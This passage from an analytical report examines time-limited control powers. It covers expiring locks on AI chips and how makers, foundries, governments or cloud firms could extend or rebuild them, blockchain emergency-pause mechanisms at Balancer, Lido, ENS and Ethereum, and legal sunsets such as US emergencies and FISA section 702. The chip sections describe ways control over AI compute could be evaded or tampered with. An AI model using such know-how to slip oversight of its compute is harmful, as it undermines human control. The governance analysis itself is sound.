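Even with that rule, the maker could later add a second lock in firmware. A chip works only if every layer it depends on lets it work, so a release in the circuit removes the controller's lock but not any other. Someone who controls a lower layer can undo the expiry, but someone who controls a higher layer can also create a similar power without undoing it. Owners could protect themselves if the chip let them refuse all further updates and keep running, but they would also have to go without security fixes.

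### The cost of an expiry that nobody can change

If the release fails because of a firmware mistake, the maker can send out a correction, but a mistake in the circuit, such as the wrong public key for a time server, may be fixable only by replacing the chip. Such a mistake could affect a very large number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

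Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners must replace their hardware if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. If somebody learned in 2029 to forge the time servers' signatures, they could free every chip three years early, and no update could stop them.

Petrie would protect against such surprises by giving each chip several kinds of security block. Some would use different cryptographic methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers, and some would use no cryptography at all. A single discovery would then not defeat every block, but release would be more fragile because the chip becomes fully usable only if every kind of block releases properly. With four kinds, each with an independent 99% chance of having a sound release design, the chance that all four work is about 96%. In the other 4% of cases, the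 fault would affect every chip of that design.

A designer could reduce the risk by wiring the latest possible end date into the circuit and letting firmware set an earlier one. The maker could then use firmware to correct a release that was going to fail, but not to postpone the date in the circuit. The controller would have to trust the maker not to free the chips early. Before mass production, the maker could also build a small batch with an end date a month away and check whether the chips become free.

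### The foundry

The foundry, which manufactures the chips, can't alter the circuits of chips it has delivered, but it could leave the release out of later chips or add another lock to them. Ansari considers tampering during design, packaging or manufacture a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one alteration can affect an entire production run. Ansari is mainly concerned with adversaries who want to escape control, but a state that wanted to prolong control could tamper in the same way.

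According to Ansari, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States manufactured the most advanced logic chips as of 2023. A state seeking to extend or rebuild an expired power would therefore have few companies to pressure, but inspectors would also have few to watch. Petrie proposes auditing the final chip design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the audited design.

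### Governments and cloud companies

The state with legal authority over the chip maker could order it to sign an extension. O'Gara and colleagues note that the leading companies in chip design, manufacturing and manufacturing equipment are mostly in countries allied with the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. The American government could therefore order Nvidia to sign new firmware, require American data centres to install it, and make foreign buyers accept it as a condition of export.

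A new statute would be public, but a confidential order to one company might not be. No circuit can prevent either, because the government would be giving orders to people. The designer could make such an order less effective by requiring firmware signatures from organisations in two rival jurisdictions, so that neither government could compel both. This would also let either government block an urgent security repair.

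Cloud companies could extend an expired power without a key or a new law, because they can refuse service. Developers who rent chips from them would still depend on them after the controller's authority over the chips expired. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. If those five companies agreed to keep asking for the old controller's approval before any large training run, much of the controller's power would survive even though every chip had been released.

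This would be easy to start, since Ansari classes refusal of service as currently deployable and reports that cloud companies already use it widely. Customers would notice the refusal, though perhaps not that the companies were acting together. They could move to a provider in another country or buy their own chips. Even if all five companies refused service, computing power would fall by less than the 90% that Buterin wanted as a minimum. Competition law might also prevent the companies from agreeing to do this, unless the government had asked them to.

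### Rebuilding the power on new chips

A government could also let the old power expire and build a new one. Suppose every existing chip becomes permanently free on 1 January 2032, and from that day a new law requires every new chip to obey a new controller. If the world's total AI computing power grows *g*-fold each year and the old chips stay in use, they supply 1/*g^y* of the total after *y* years. With threefold growth, their share after two years is 1/9, or about 11%.

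Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the world's stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025. The latest published estimate, in Epoch's *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026, is that capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. The table shows the share of computing power that would still come from the freed chips at each of these rates and at a slower one.

| Years after the expiry | Twofold growth | 2.6-fold growth | Threefold growth |
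|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the new controller would have authority over 90% of it in about two years and five months. If it doubles each year, that would take about three years and four months. Installation would add a little time, since Epoch assumes in its main scenario that chips start running about three months after they are sold.

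The growth rate could fall before 2032. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

The assumption that old chips stay in use is reasonable for the first few years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* infers from OpenAI's long rental contracts that its chips stay in use for several years. If owners retired old chips, the freed share would shrink faster than in the table.

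A law that covered only newly designed chips would work more slowly, because manufacturers keep selling a design for some time after they introduce it. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, and that a generation of chips still tends to take about four years from its introduction to fall below half of that total.

The new controller would also need authority over nearly every manufacturer. Nvidia's chips supplied just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate. If Nvidia supplied 60% of new capacity and only its chips had the new lock, the controller would reach about 51% of the total after two years, assuming capacity grew 2.6-fold a year. Its share could never exceed 60% without other makers. A rival state with its own chip industry could therefore keep a large part of the world's computing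 power outside the new scheme.

### When the replacement starts early

Everyone would know the expiry date years in advance, so the replacement could begin before then. If chips made from January 2030 onwards had an end date of 2042, the expiry in 2032 would free only the older ones. At 2.6-fold annual growth, these would supply about 15% of total computing power, so the controller would keep most of its power without a break.

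The same problem arises if each chip's term starts when the chip leaves the factory. With five-year terms, only chips more than five years old would be free of the controller's authority, and they would supply 0.8% of the world's AI computing power. Each term would end on time, but the controller would always have authority over more than 99% of the total. To end the controller's power, authority over all chips would have to expire on the same calendar date, even for chips made shortly before it, and existing chips cannot enforce that date on chips made later.

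### What a law or treaty would have to forbid

If a treaty only prohibited renewal of the old mandate, governments could still create a new body with a new key. An effective ban would have to cover any chip that, after the agreed date, needs a message from an outside party to keep working. It would have to apply to locks in both firmware and circuits, and to both updates for old chips and sales of new ones. It would also have to stop governments and companies from making exports, warranties or cloud services conditional on accepting such a lock.

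The American wording of June 2026 on kill switches is much weaker than this, because it doesn't forbid anyone to build or require one.

A broad ban could also cover ordinary commercial products, such as Nvidia's time-limited software licences. The drafters could exempt locks that a customer chooses freely. But if every manufacturer sold only locked chips and treated each purchase as a free choice, the exemption would defeat the ban, so customers would need the right to buy an unlocked version.

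The drafters would also have to decide how much of the controller's power should end. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that a pause needs technical, tracking and legal measures together, and it combines offline licensing with export controls, production limits, a chip registry and identity checks on buyers. If a treaty ended only the licensing, states could still decide who received new chips and how many. Ending all of these measures would require states to give up export controls they already use, and few would agree. A ban on licensing locks alone seems more achievable, but buyers who depend on new chips would still be exposed to pressure from the countries that make them.

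The states that signed the treaty could later amend it or withdraw from it, so the rule about the layer beneath also applies to the ban. If the old chips had a fixed release and their owners could refuse updates, rebuilding the power to 90% would still take more than two years at the present rate of growth. A firmware extension could restore it on the old chips in months.

### What inspectors could show outsiders

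Inspectors could study the design before the expiry date. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend using open-source components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the guarantee processor so that the public can examine how it checks the rules. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the factory had followed the published design.

Petrie's method of taking apart a sample of chips works well if every chip has been altered, because any one of them would reveal the alteration. If only 1% of chips have an extra lock, inspectors need a random sample of 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the imaging never misses a lock. If only one chip in a thousand has the lock, they need about 3,000. At $25,000 per H100, the figure Epoch uses in its estimates, taking apart those samples would destroy $7.5 million and $75 million worth of chips. Inspectors should choose the sample themselves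 from working data centres, because a maker that selected the chips could leave out the altered ones.

In Petrie's 2024 design, attestation also lets a regulator check that owners have installed an update. It would be a weaker check on the maker, because the maker keeps the list of genuine device keys and writes the software that produces the report. A dishonest maker could make the chip falsely report that its firmware contained the promised expiry.

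After the expiry date, any owner could run a more convincing test by giving the chip the release message, disconnecting it from every network, and trying to run it for longer than its last licence allowed. If the chip kept working, the controller's lock on it would have ended. Thousands of owners could repeat the test, so a general failure would be very hard to conceal. The test could not rule out a second lock set to activate on a later date or message, so inspectors would still need to examine the circuits and firmware.

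Ansari argues that hardware rules should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because perfect protection isn't realistic. The survey cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI, in which the highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware samples. The scheme describes that level as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Ansari's standard is mainly meant to catch owners who attack their own chips. To verify an expiry, inspectors would have to be equally suspicious of the maker and the controller. Countries that import the chips would have good reason to supply these inspectors, who would need access to each new model as well as to the chips covered by the original agreement.

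## Software-enforced expiry of emergency powers at Balancer, Lido and Ethereum

Several financial services that run on blockchains have emergency powers with an end date written in code. A *blockchain* is a shared record that many independent computers keep in sync. A *smart contract* is a program stored on that record. All the computers run it on the same inputs and must reach the same result, and nobody can edit the code after publication unless its developers left a way to do so.

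An end date is much easier to enforce on a blockchain than on an AI chip. Each block carries a timestamp that other computers on the network check, so a contract has a clock that no user can speed up. The contract can also look up whether anybody has renewed a power, so nobody can hide a renewal from it as an owner could from a chip. Balancer, Lido and Ethereum are therefore weak evidence that a chip could detect an expiry, but better evidence of what people do as the date approaches.

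### Balancer's pause windows

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs mainly on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit tokens in *pools*, and traders swap tokens with the pools. In the exchange's second version, a single contract called the Vault held the deposits. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes a switch that stopped trading and new deposits but still let users withdraw their money. After the first three months, nobody could use the switch, including Balancer's developers, and Balancer called the exchange "unstoppable".

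Balancer's code lets an authorised person pause the contract until day 90, the end of the *pause window*. During the 30-day *buffer period* that follows, they can lift a pause but not start one. On day 120 the contract disregards any pause still in force, and trading resumes. Without the buffer, a pause that began on day 89 would have ended a day later, perhaps before anyone had fixed the fault. This is authority expiry with run on silence, because the pools would have ended up running freely even if everyone at Balancer had disappeared during a pause.

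At launch, only an account that required several people's signatures could pause the Vault. Within a week, Balancer worried that the signers might not coordinate quickly enough in an emergency, so it also gave the power to a single address controlled by a handful of people in different time zones. This greatly weakened the signature requirement, but the address could not move anyone's money, and its power to pause would expire in less than three months.

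Balancer creates pools from *factories*, contracts that each produce one type of pool, and the pause window runs from the launch of the factory. Version 5 of its *composable stable pools*, which hold tokens of similar value, had a window of about six months, so nobody could ever pause a pool created in the seventh month. The power to pause therefore ended on the same date for all pools from one factory. A controller's power over AI chips would likewise have to end on the same date for all of them if it were really to end.

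Balancer changed course in 2024 and gave version 6 a window of four years and a buffer of 180 days. A flaw in another type of pool had caused losses in 2023, and Balancer's contributors thought they could have avoided those losses entirely if every affected pool could still have been paused. They had also begun working with Hypernative, a company that monitors blockchains for attacks and might one day trigger a pause itself. They recognised that somebody could coerce the people in charge into pausing the pools and then removing everyone else's right to restart them. That would shut the exchange down for good, though users could still withdraw their money.

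The new window, which on Ethereum lasts until late February 2028, applied only to new pools. Balancer could not reopen the window on existing version 5 pools. It could stop the old factory from making more version 5 pools, but depositors had to decide whether to move.

### The theft of November 2025

On 3 November 2025, an attacker stole more than $100 million from Balancer's composable stable pools by exploiting how their code rounded numbers. The version 5 pools' pause windows had expired, so nobody could pause them. The version 6 pools were still within their windows, and they stopped trading about 20 minutes after the attack was detected.

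Nobody assigned pools to the two versions at random, so comparing their losses doesn't isolate the effect of the emergency pause. Version 5 pools were older and held different tokens in different amounts, and the attacker chose which to attack first. Twenty minutes is also a long time in a theft of this kind, because a program can empty a pool in a single transaction. Some version 5 pools would probably have lost their money even if they could still have been paused. The total theft is therefore only an upper limit on the losses caused by the expiry. A closer estimate would require the losses for each version, the amount each held beforehand, and the share that left after a pause would have taken effect.

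Even so, the expiry clearly had a downside. People were ready to stop an attack in progress, but code meant to protect users from those people prevented them from acting. The benefit is harder to see, since there is no list of the abuses the expiry prevented by making the old pools impossible to pause.

Balancer has also made its remaining power quicker to use. According to Balancer's *Emergency subDAO*, the committee that can pause pools has seven members, and after a security review Balancer reduced the quorum from four to three so that it could respond faster. Balancer also authorised the committee to install software, managed by Hypernative, that can pause version 6 pools during an exploit. Replacing a member no longer needs a separate vote. Each change is reasonable, but together they let fewer people exercise a four-year power than the original design required.

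### Berachain stops its whole chain

Berachain is a separate blockchain whose main exchange used a version of Balancer's code with the same weakness. On the day of the theft, Berachain's *validators*, the operators who add new blocks to the record, agreed to stop the whole chain while developers prepared an emergency change to the software. This also stopped every other application on Berachain, although the flaw did not affect most of them.

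No contract gave the validators the power to halt the chain, and none could have set an end date for it, because validators run the layer beneath the contracts. The quorum was the number of operators who had to stop to halt the chain. A small, well-coordinated group can do this within hours. Ethereum has far more validators, and they kept producing blocks throughout the theft.

A halt of this kind is so disruptive that operators have good reason to save it for serious emergencies, and it is a poor substitute for a pause that affects only one pool. If a narrow emergency power has lapsed, the people facing the next emergency may use a broader one that never had a time limit. With AI chips, that might mean cutting off the electricity to a data centre.

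### Lido's GateSeal and its renewals

Lido accepts deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency, and uses them for *staking*, which means locking up ether to help run Ethereum in return for payment. Depositors receive a token called stETH that they can trade while their ether is staked. Holders of a second token, LDO, govern Lido through a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), whose votes can directly change Lido's contracts. Those votes take days, which is too slow to stop a theft.

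In 2023, Lido therefore gave a committee a deliberately limited power to pause withdrawals. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a contract that can pause certain other contracts only once, for a fixed time, and that expires within a year if nobody uses it. Under the first terms, set out in *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, any three of the six members could stop withdrawals for six days. Three members worked on Lido and three were outsiders, and their power ended on 1 May 2024. A captured committee could have delayed withdrawals by at most six days, and the DAO could have ended the pause sooner.

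Lido did not want to depend on a committee at all, and called the short life of each GateSeal an "inconvenience bomb". Somebody would have to deploy a new contract every year, have it checked and get it through a vote, and Lido intended this nuisance to push the DAO towards a permanent solution.

*Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* (2024), the proposal for the first renewal, argued that a mistaken pause would do limited harm, while an unexpected flaw could do a great deal. LDO holders approved it in a preliminary vote, with 56.1 million tokens in favor and 90 against. The main phase of the binding vote ended on 25 April, six days before the old GateSeal expired. The renewal came with requests that at least one committee member be replaced and that the committee hold a practice drill by the end of June. Without an expiry date, the DAO would have had no obvious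 occasion to make these requests.

One participant in that discussion described how Lido could eventually do without the committee. Lido would first let anyone pause the contracts by proving that the code had broken one of a set of basic rules. Later, once developers had stopped changing the code and had proved mathematically that it could not break those rules, the DAO could remove the ability to pause the contracts.

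The next renewal lengthened the pause from six days to 11, giving the committee more power because the body supervising it had become slower. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains that Lido had just extended its binding votes from three days to five, and wanted a pause to last for two votes and one extra day.

The renewal again met almost no opposition. A later post in the *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* discussion reports 50,107,878 tokens in favour and 36 against, from 294 participants. A binding vote at Lido needs support from 5% of all LDO, or 50 million tokens. The renewal passed that threshold by only about 108,000 tokens, so low turnout was a far greater threat to the committee's power than opposition.

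Under the new terms, that power would have ended on 1 March 2026, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*. Before then, Lido replaced the GateSeals again, this time as one item among wider technical upgrades, and the new ones ran until September and December 2026.

### CircuitBreaker replaces the yearly vote

The inconvenience bomb led to a different permanent solution from the one described in 2024. In *CircuitBreaker*, a contributor posting as azat_s (2026) proposed a contract that keeps the committees but removes the yearly vote on them. The proposal reports that nobody had triggered a GateSeal in three years, while the work of replacing GateSeals grew with every contract Lido added.

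| Year approved | Mechanism | Length of pause | When the committee's power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GateSeal | 6 days | 1 May 2024 |
| 2024 | GateSeal | 6 days | 1 April 2025 |
| 2025 | GateSeal | 11 days | 1 March 2026 |
| 2026 | CircuitBreaker | 21 days | If it misses its yearly signal |

Lido's *CircuitBreaker* calls the signal a *heartbeat*. At least once a year, each committee must send a transaction that renews its authority for a year from that moment. A committee that misses the deadline can no longer pause anything, and only the DAO can reinstate it. The DAO can change the interval to anything between 30 days and three years. A committee that pauses a contract loses its power over that contract, but its authority over any others it covers is automatically renewed for a year.

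The longer pause is again due to slow voting. A binding vote takes five days, a second five-day vote may be needed if too few people vote in the first, and a further mandatory delay lasts at least four days. That makes 14 days, and azat_s added seven for analysis and preparation.

c4lvin, at the research firm Four Pillars, takes a favourable view of the change. In c4lvin (2026), in *Lido's CircuitBreaker*, the new contract removes the burden of redeployment while preserving GateSeal's security properties. That is right about the limits on each pause. A committee can still use its power over a contract only once, can't touch anyone's money, and can't choose how long the pause lasts. The heartbeat is even an improvement in one respect, because it exposes a committee that has lost its keys or stopped paying attention. GateSeal had no such test.

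But the change also reverses what happens when the DAO does nothing. A GateSeal expired unless LDO holders voted for a new one, whereas a CircuitBreaker committee keeps its power unless they vote to remove it, as long as it sends one transaction a year. The need for 50 million votes, which used to work against the committee, now protects it. The yearly heartbeat transaction is good evidence that the committee still exists, but not that anyone else still wants it to have the power. Under the same rule, the controller of an AI chip could renew its own authority over the chip.

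One supporter replied that any gap between an old GateSeal and its replacement would leave the contracts unprotected, just as AI tools were making flaws easier to find and exploit. Asked how long a decentralised service could justify a central power to pause it, azat_s answered "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond". Proving the whole system correct mathematically would take years, and even code that meets its specification can fail if the specification is wrong. By azat_s's standard the power might be justified indefinitely, which is a good reason for somebody other than its holder to review it periodically.

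LDO holders did not appear to share the worry. *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker* records 54.32 million tokens cast for the change in May 2026 and none against. A binding vote followed on transferring the power to pause 11 contracts. *What the vote is about*, the guide to that vote, doesn't give the result, but by August Lido's list of its contracts included CircuitBreaker and no longer included GateSeal.

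### Extending an emergency power over governance

Lido also has a temporary power over its own governance system. Since 2025, an arrangement called Dual Governance has let holders of stETH delay decisions by holders of LDO. *LIP-28 Dual Governance* explains that a decision has to wait if objectors lock up stETH worth 1% of the ether deposited with Lido, and the wait grows as they lock up more. At 10%, no decision takes effect until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their ether.

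The developers worried that such complicated code might contain a serious flaw, so they gave a seven-member committee the power to switch it off. Four members can declare an emergency, and five can then disable Dual Governance and return Lido to ordinary LDO voting. This power was due to end on 20 June 2026.

*Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed moving the date to 20 June 2027. The stated reasons were that AI tools were uncovering flaws faster across the industry and that researchers had recently reported weaknesses in Lido, though nobody had exploited them. The members and quorums would stay the same. The proposal included a commitment to a reassessment before the new date, but the code does not require one. All seven members signed messages agreeing to serve for the extra year.

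This was the simplest of Lido's extensions to implement, because the contract lets the DAO replace one date with another. The proposal went into binding vote 201 along with three unrelated items, including a higher spending limit and a change to how often one part of the system reports. The voters' guide, *What the vote is about*, explains how to check each item but doesn't record the outcome.

The committee couldn't extend its own term, which is a better arrangement than the heartbeat. But the LDO holders who voted on the extension weren't neutral either. Dual Governance exists to restrain them, and the emergency power can remove that restraint, so they were voting on whether to prolong a power that might one day benefit them. As a safeguard, the proposal had to pass through Dual Governance itself, which gave stETH holders the chance to delay it.

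Dual Governance also weakened the time limit on GateSeal pauses. If objecting stETH holders are holding up the DAO, a pause may run out before the DAO can act. Lido therefore created a second committee that can, in those circumstances, extend the pause until the DAO lifts it, so a pause could last as long as governance remains deadlocked. *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee* shows that the second committee had the same six members as the first, with a quorum of five instead of three.

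### A renewal that failed at ENS

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, is a rare example of voters refusing a renewal. In 2024 its DAO set up a Security Council whose only power was to cancel proposals during the two-day wait after they won a vote. Any four of its eight members could cancel a proposal they judged malicious. alextnetto.eth's *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council* limited the council's authority to two years to avoid perpetuating centralised power. After the deadline, anyone can send the transaction that removes the council's power, so the expiry needs one person to act but doesn't need the cooperation of anyone who might prefer the council to stay.

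The power was due to end on 24 July 2026. *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council* proposed another two years, with one change of member. It also proposed a new contract whose end date the DAO could extend with a single vote but the council could not extend by itself. Renewal seemed routine until it became part of a dispute over a plan to give the ENS Foundation more control. One council member had said he would cancel that plan if it passed without wide support from outside ENS Labs, the company that develops the service. A delegate who favoured the plan then announced they were voting against renewal, because enough council members would probably veto the plan.

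The binding vote, *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026), failed by 3.86 million tokens to 1.14 million. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that Nick Johnson, an ENS co-founder who controls an estimated 3.26 million tokens, voted against it. If he used them all, everyone else cast only about 600,000 votes against, and the renewal would have passed without him. Johnson said he supported renewing the council, but not with those members.

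The refusal led the DAO to elect new members, raise the quorum from four to five, and set narrower conditions for using the veto. ENS (2026) announced on 20 July that voters had approved the new council, four days before the old one's power expired. The new council's term lasts until July 2028. The deadline forced a discussion about a power that people might otherwise have left alone, which is what advocates of expiry hope for.

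It also strengthened the person with the most votes, Johnson, who wrote the final proposal and has a seat on the new council. One critic in the earlier discussion had objected that a council can't protect anyone from the largest token holder if that holder can remove it. The same would be true of an AI chip controller whose mandate depended on a state it was supposed to restrain.

### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

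Ethereum's code contained a deadline for seven years, and its developers postponed it six times. Until 2022, Ethereum depended on *mining*, in which computers competed to solve a puzzle and the winner added the next block. The developers planned to replace mining with staking, but feared that miners would resist because they had paid for expensive equipment. In 2015, the developers therefore added a rule, known as the *difficulty bomb*, that would gradually make the puzzle too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

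The rule divided the current block number by 100,000, rounded down to get k, and added 2^(k − 2) to the difficulty of the puzzle. The addition doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 16 days at a normal pace of one block in 14 seconds. In a million blocks, a little over five months, it grew 1,024-fold. Its effect went unnoticed for a long time, then quickly became severe. By October 2017, blocks were taking about 30 seconds.

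Developers postponed the bomb by making the rule use a lower block number than the real one. The first postponement took effect at block 4,370,000, where k was 43 and the rule was adding 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion. Subtracting three million from the block number reduced k to 13, so the rule added only 2,048.

| Date | Upgrade | Total blocks subtracted | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Byzantium | 3 million | Yes |
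| February 2019 | Constantinople | 5 million | Yes |
| January 2020 | Muir Glacier | 9 million | None |
| August 2021 | London | 9.7 million | Yes |
| December 2021 | Arrow Glacier | 10.7 million | None |
| June 2022 | Gray Glacier | 11.4 million | None |

For each of these extensions, the teams that write Ethereum's software had to agree on a new number and publish it. Miners, exchanges and everyone else who ran the software then had to install the new version by a particular block, or be left on a version of the chain that was slowing down. No committee had the authority to grant an extension, and token holders didn't vote on it. The process needed the consent of many more people than three of six committee members, yet it produced an extension every time.

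The bomb was probably delayed each time because it was a stop-on-silence design. Letting the deadline pass would have hurt every Ethereum user before staking was ready to take over, so no one had to be persuaded that mining deserved another year. When a GateSeal or a Balancer pause window ends, users lose some protection but the service keeps running, so letting the date pass is a realistic choice. Permission expiry on an AI chip is more like the bomb, because a lapse would interrupt service.

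The deadlines also forced upgrades at inconvenient times. Developers misjudged when the bomb would start to slow the chain and left a postponement out of one major upgrade. Muir Glacier followed less than four weeks later, so everyone running a node had to install new software again over the New Year.

The bomb arguably kept up the pressure to finish the move to staking. Ethereum switched in September 2022, only 77 days after Gray Glacier, the last extension. But the bomb could not force miners to stop. Some who wanted to continue copied the software, removed the bomb and started their own chain, EthereumPoW.

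## Technical expiry compared with legal sunsets

Legislatures put end dates on powers long before programmers did. How well those dates hold depends heavily on who must act for the power to continue. This may be the official who holds the power, a legislature, the parties to a treaty or a single state.

### Emergencies that the president renews

A US Senate committee set up in 1973 found 470 powers that Congress had given presidents for past crises and never taken back. The Conference Board's *National Emergencies* traces the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to that finding. The Act ended the existing emergencies. Under it, a new emergency ends automatically after one year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

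The president therefore needs nobody else's consent. The first emergency under the Act began in November 1979, after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, and by November 2025 presidents had renewed it 46 times. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Judging by the dates in that list, about 51 were still in effect, up from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019). Most emergencies rely on a 1977 economic sanctions law, and these last nearly nine years on average, according to The Conference Board.

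Of the 40 or so emergencies that have ended, only five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. One was for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Another protected Russian government property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons. It ran out in June 2013, but the president had declared a new emergency covering the same property a year earlier.

Renewal of national emergencies has become routine. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records that a single notice on 12 January 2026 continued five of them. In 2014, the president ended the original measures taken under an emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place, and it was still in effect in 2026.

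Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019, Donald Trump vetoed a resolution to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Joe Biden ended that emergency in 2021, and Trump reinstated it in 2025. The Brennan Center lists only one emergency that Congress ended, the one for COVID-19.

A long emergency isn't necessarily abusive, and Congress might have renewed many of these sanctions if the Act had required it to. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, found surprisingly little abuse of emergency powers before 2019 and attributes this to a tradition of presidential self-restraint. The yearly deadline can't have done much to prevent abuse, because the president's notice, like the yearly signal from Lido's committees, shows only that the holder wants to keep the power.

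A House bill, the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act*, would reverse the default. Under the text on congress.wiki, a president would lose an emergency power unless Congress approved it. The president also couldn't declare a new emergency over substantially the same circumstances during the same term. Without this second rule, a president whose emergency had lapsed could declare another.

### Surveillance powers that Congress renews

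Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies can't extend it themselves. Congress renewed it at every deadline from 2008 until 2026, when renewal met opposition over how the FBI searches the collected data for information about Americans.

In April 2026, the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month renewal of the surveillance power. Congress then extended it for ten days, to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Hours before that deadline, Congress passed a second short extension, which cleared the House by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). A three-year version had stalled because House Republicans had attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate majority leader wouldn't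 support the ban, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

On 11 June, the House rejected a further extension by 198 votes to 218, and the power lapsed the next day. *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt, 2026) reports that this was the first missed deadline in nearly two decades. Democrats refused to extend the power while Bill Pulte, whom they considered unqualified, was due to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. This immediate cause had little to do with surveillance rules. Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Anyone whose vote is necessary for renewal can use the deadline to bargain for whatever they want.

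The lapse did not stop the collection. A special court authorises the programme each year, and McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that the statute lets collection continue until that authorisation runs out. The court had renewed the authorisation on 17 March, so collection could continue for about nine months after the lapse. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Shutt that he expected no immediate consequences, but Senator Chuck Grassley warned of litigation and a possible interruption. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), the director of national intelligence testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case companies began refusing to comply.

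By then, supporters were trying to revive the surveillance power through the annual defence bill, which was also to carry the Chip Security Act. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that they hoped to do so before a new Democratic majority could reform the power. A legislator who wanted the defence bill to pass would have to accept the surveillance power too.

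Section 215 of the Patriot Act followed a similar course. Congress passed it after the September 2001 attacks to let the FBI obtain court orders for business records and other "tangible things". Congress extended the original 2005 deadline several times, let the power lapse on 1 June 2015 and restored it the next day. The last extension ended on 15 March 2020, and the House and Senate passed different renewals that they never reconciled.

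Part of the power again survived, because the FBI could keep using section 215 for investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offences that had occurred by then. An investigation into a terrorist group can last for decades, so this exception had no practical end date. For new cases, the law returned to its narrower 2001 form, which covered the records of businesses such as hotels and vehicle rental companies.

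The two lapses show that a legislature can let a power expire even when the executive wants to keep it. They also show that an expiry date may limit what officials can start without ending what they are already doing.

### One treaty made permanent and one disputed ending

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. It requires states other than the five recognised nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. After 25 years, its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and they had no option to end it then.

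In May 1995, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East, but they could no longer use the prospect of another renewal to press the nuclear powers to disarm. A state can still withdraw with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but the treaty has no end date. If the parliaments that renew a chip controller's mandate could choose any length of term, they could likewise make the mandate permanent in one decision.

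UN Security Council Resolution 2231 had a fixed end date, and states disagree about what ended. In 2015, the resolution endorsed an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and provided for the removal of earlier UN sanctions. Its provisions were to terminate on 18 October 2025 unless the earlier sanctions had returned by then. Until that date, any state that had joined the agreement could complain that another had seriously broken it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions even if the other 14 Council members objected.

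France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power to do so ran out. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months also received four votes. The European states and the United States say that the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China say that the three European states had no right to use the procedure, and that the whole resolution expired on 18 October as planned.

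The United States had tried the same procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and most of the Council refused to recognise its complaint. In both disputes, the parties agreed on the date but disagreed about who was entitled to act before it. The timing in 2025 also suggests a danger in any fixed expiry, legal or technical. A controller whose power is about to end may impose a pause it would otherwise have put off, because it won't have another chance.

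### Six tests for law and hardware

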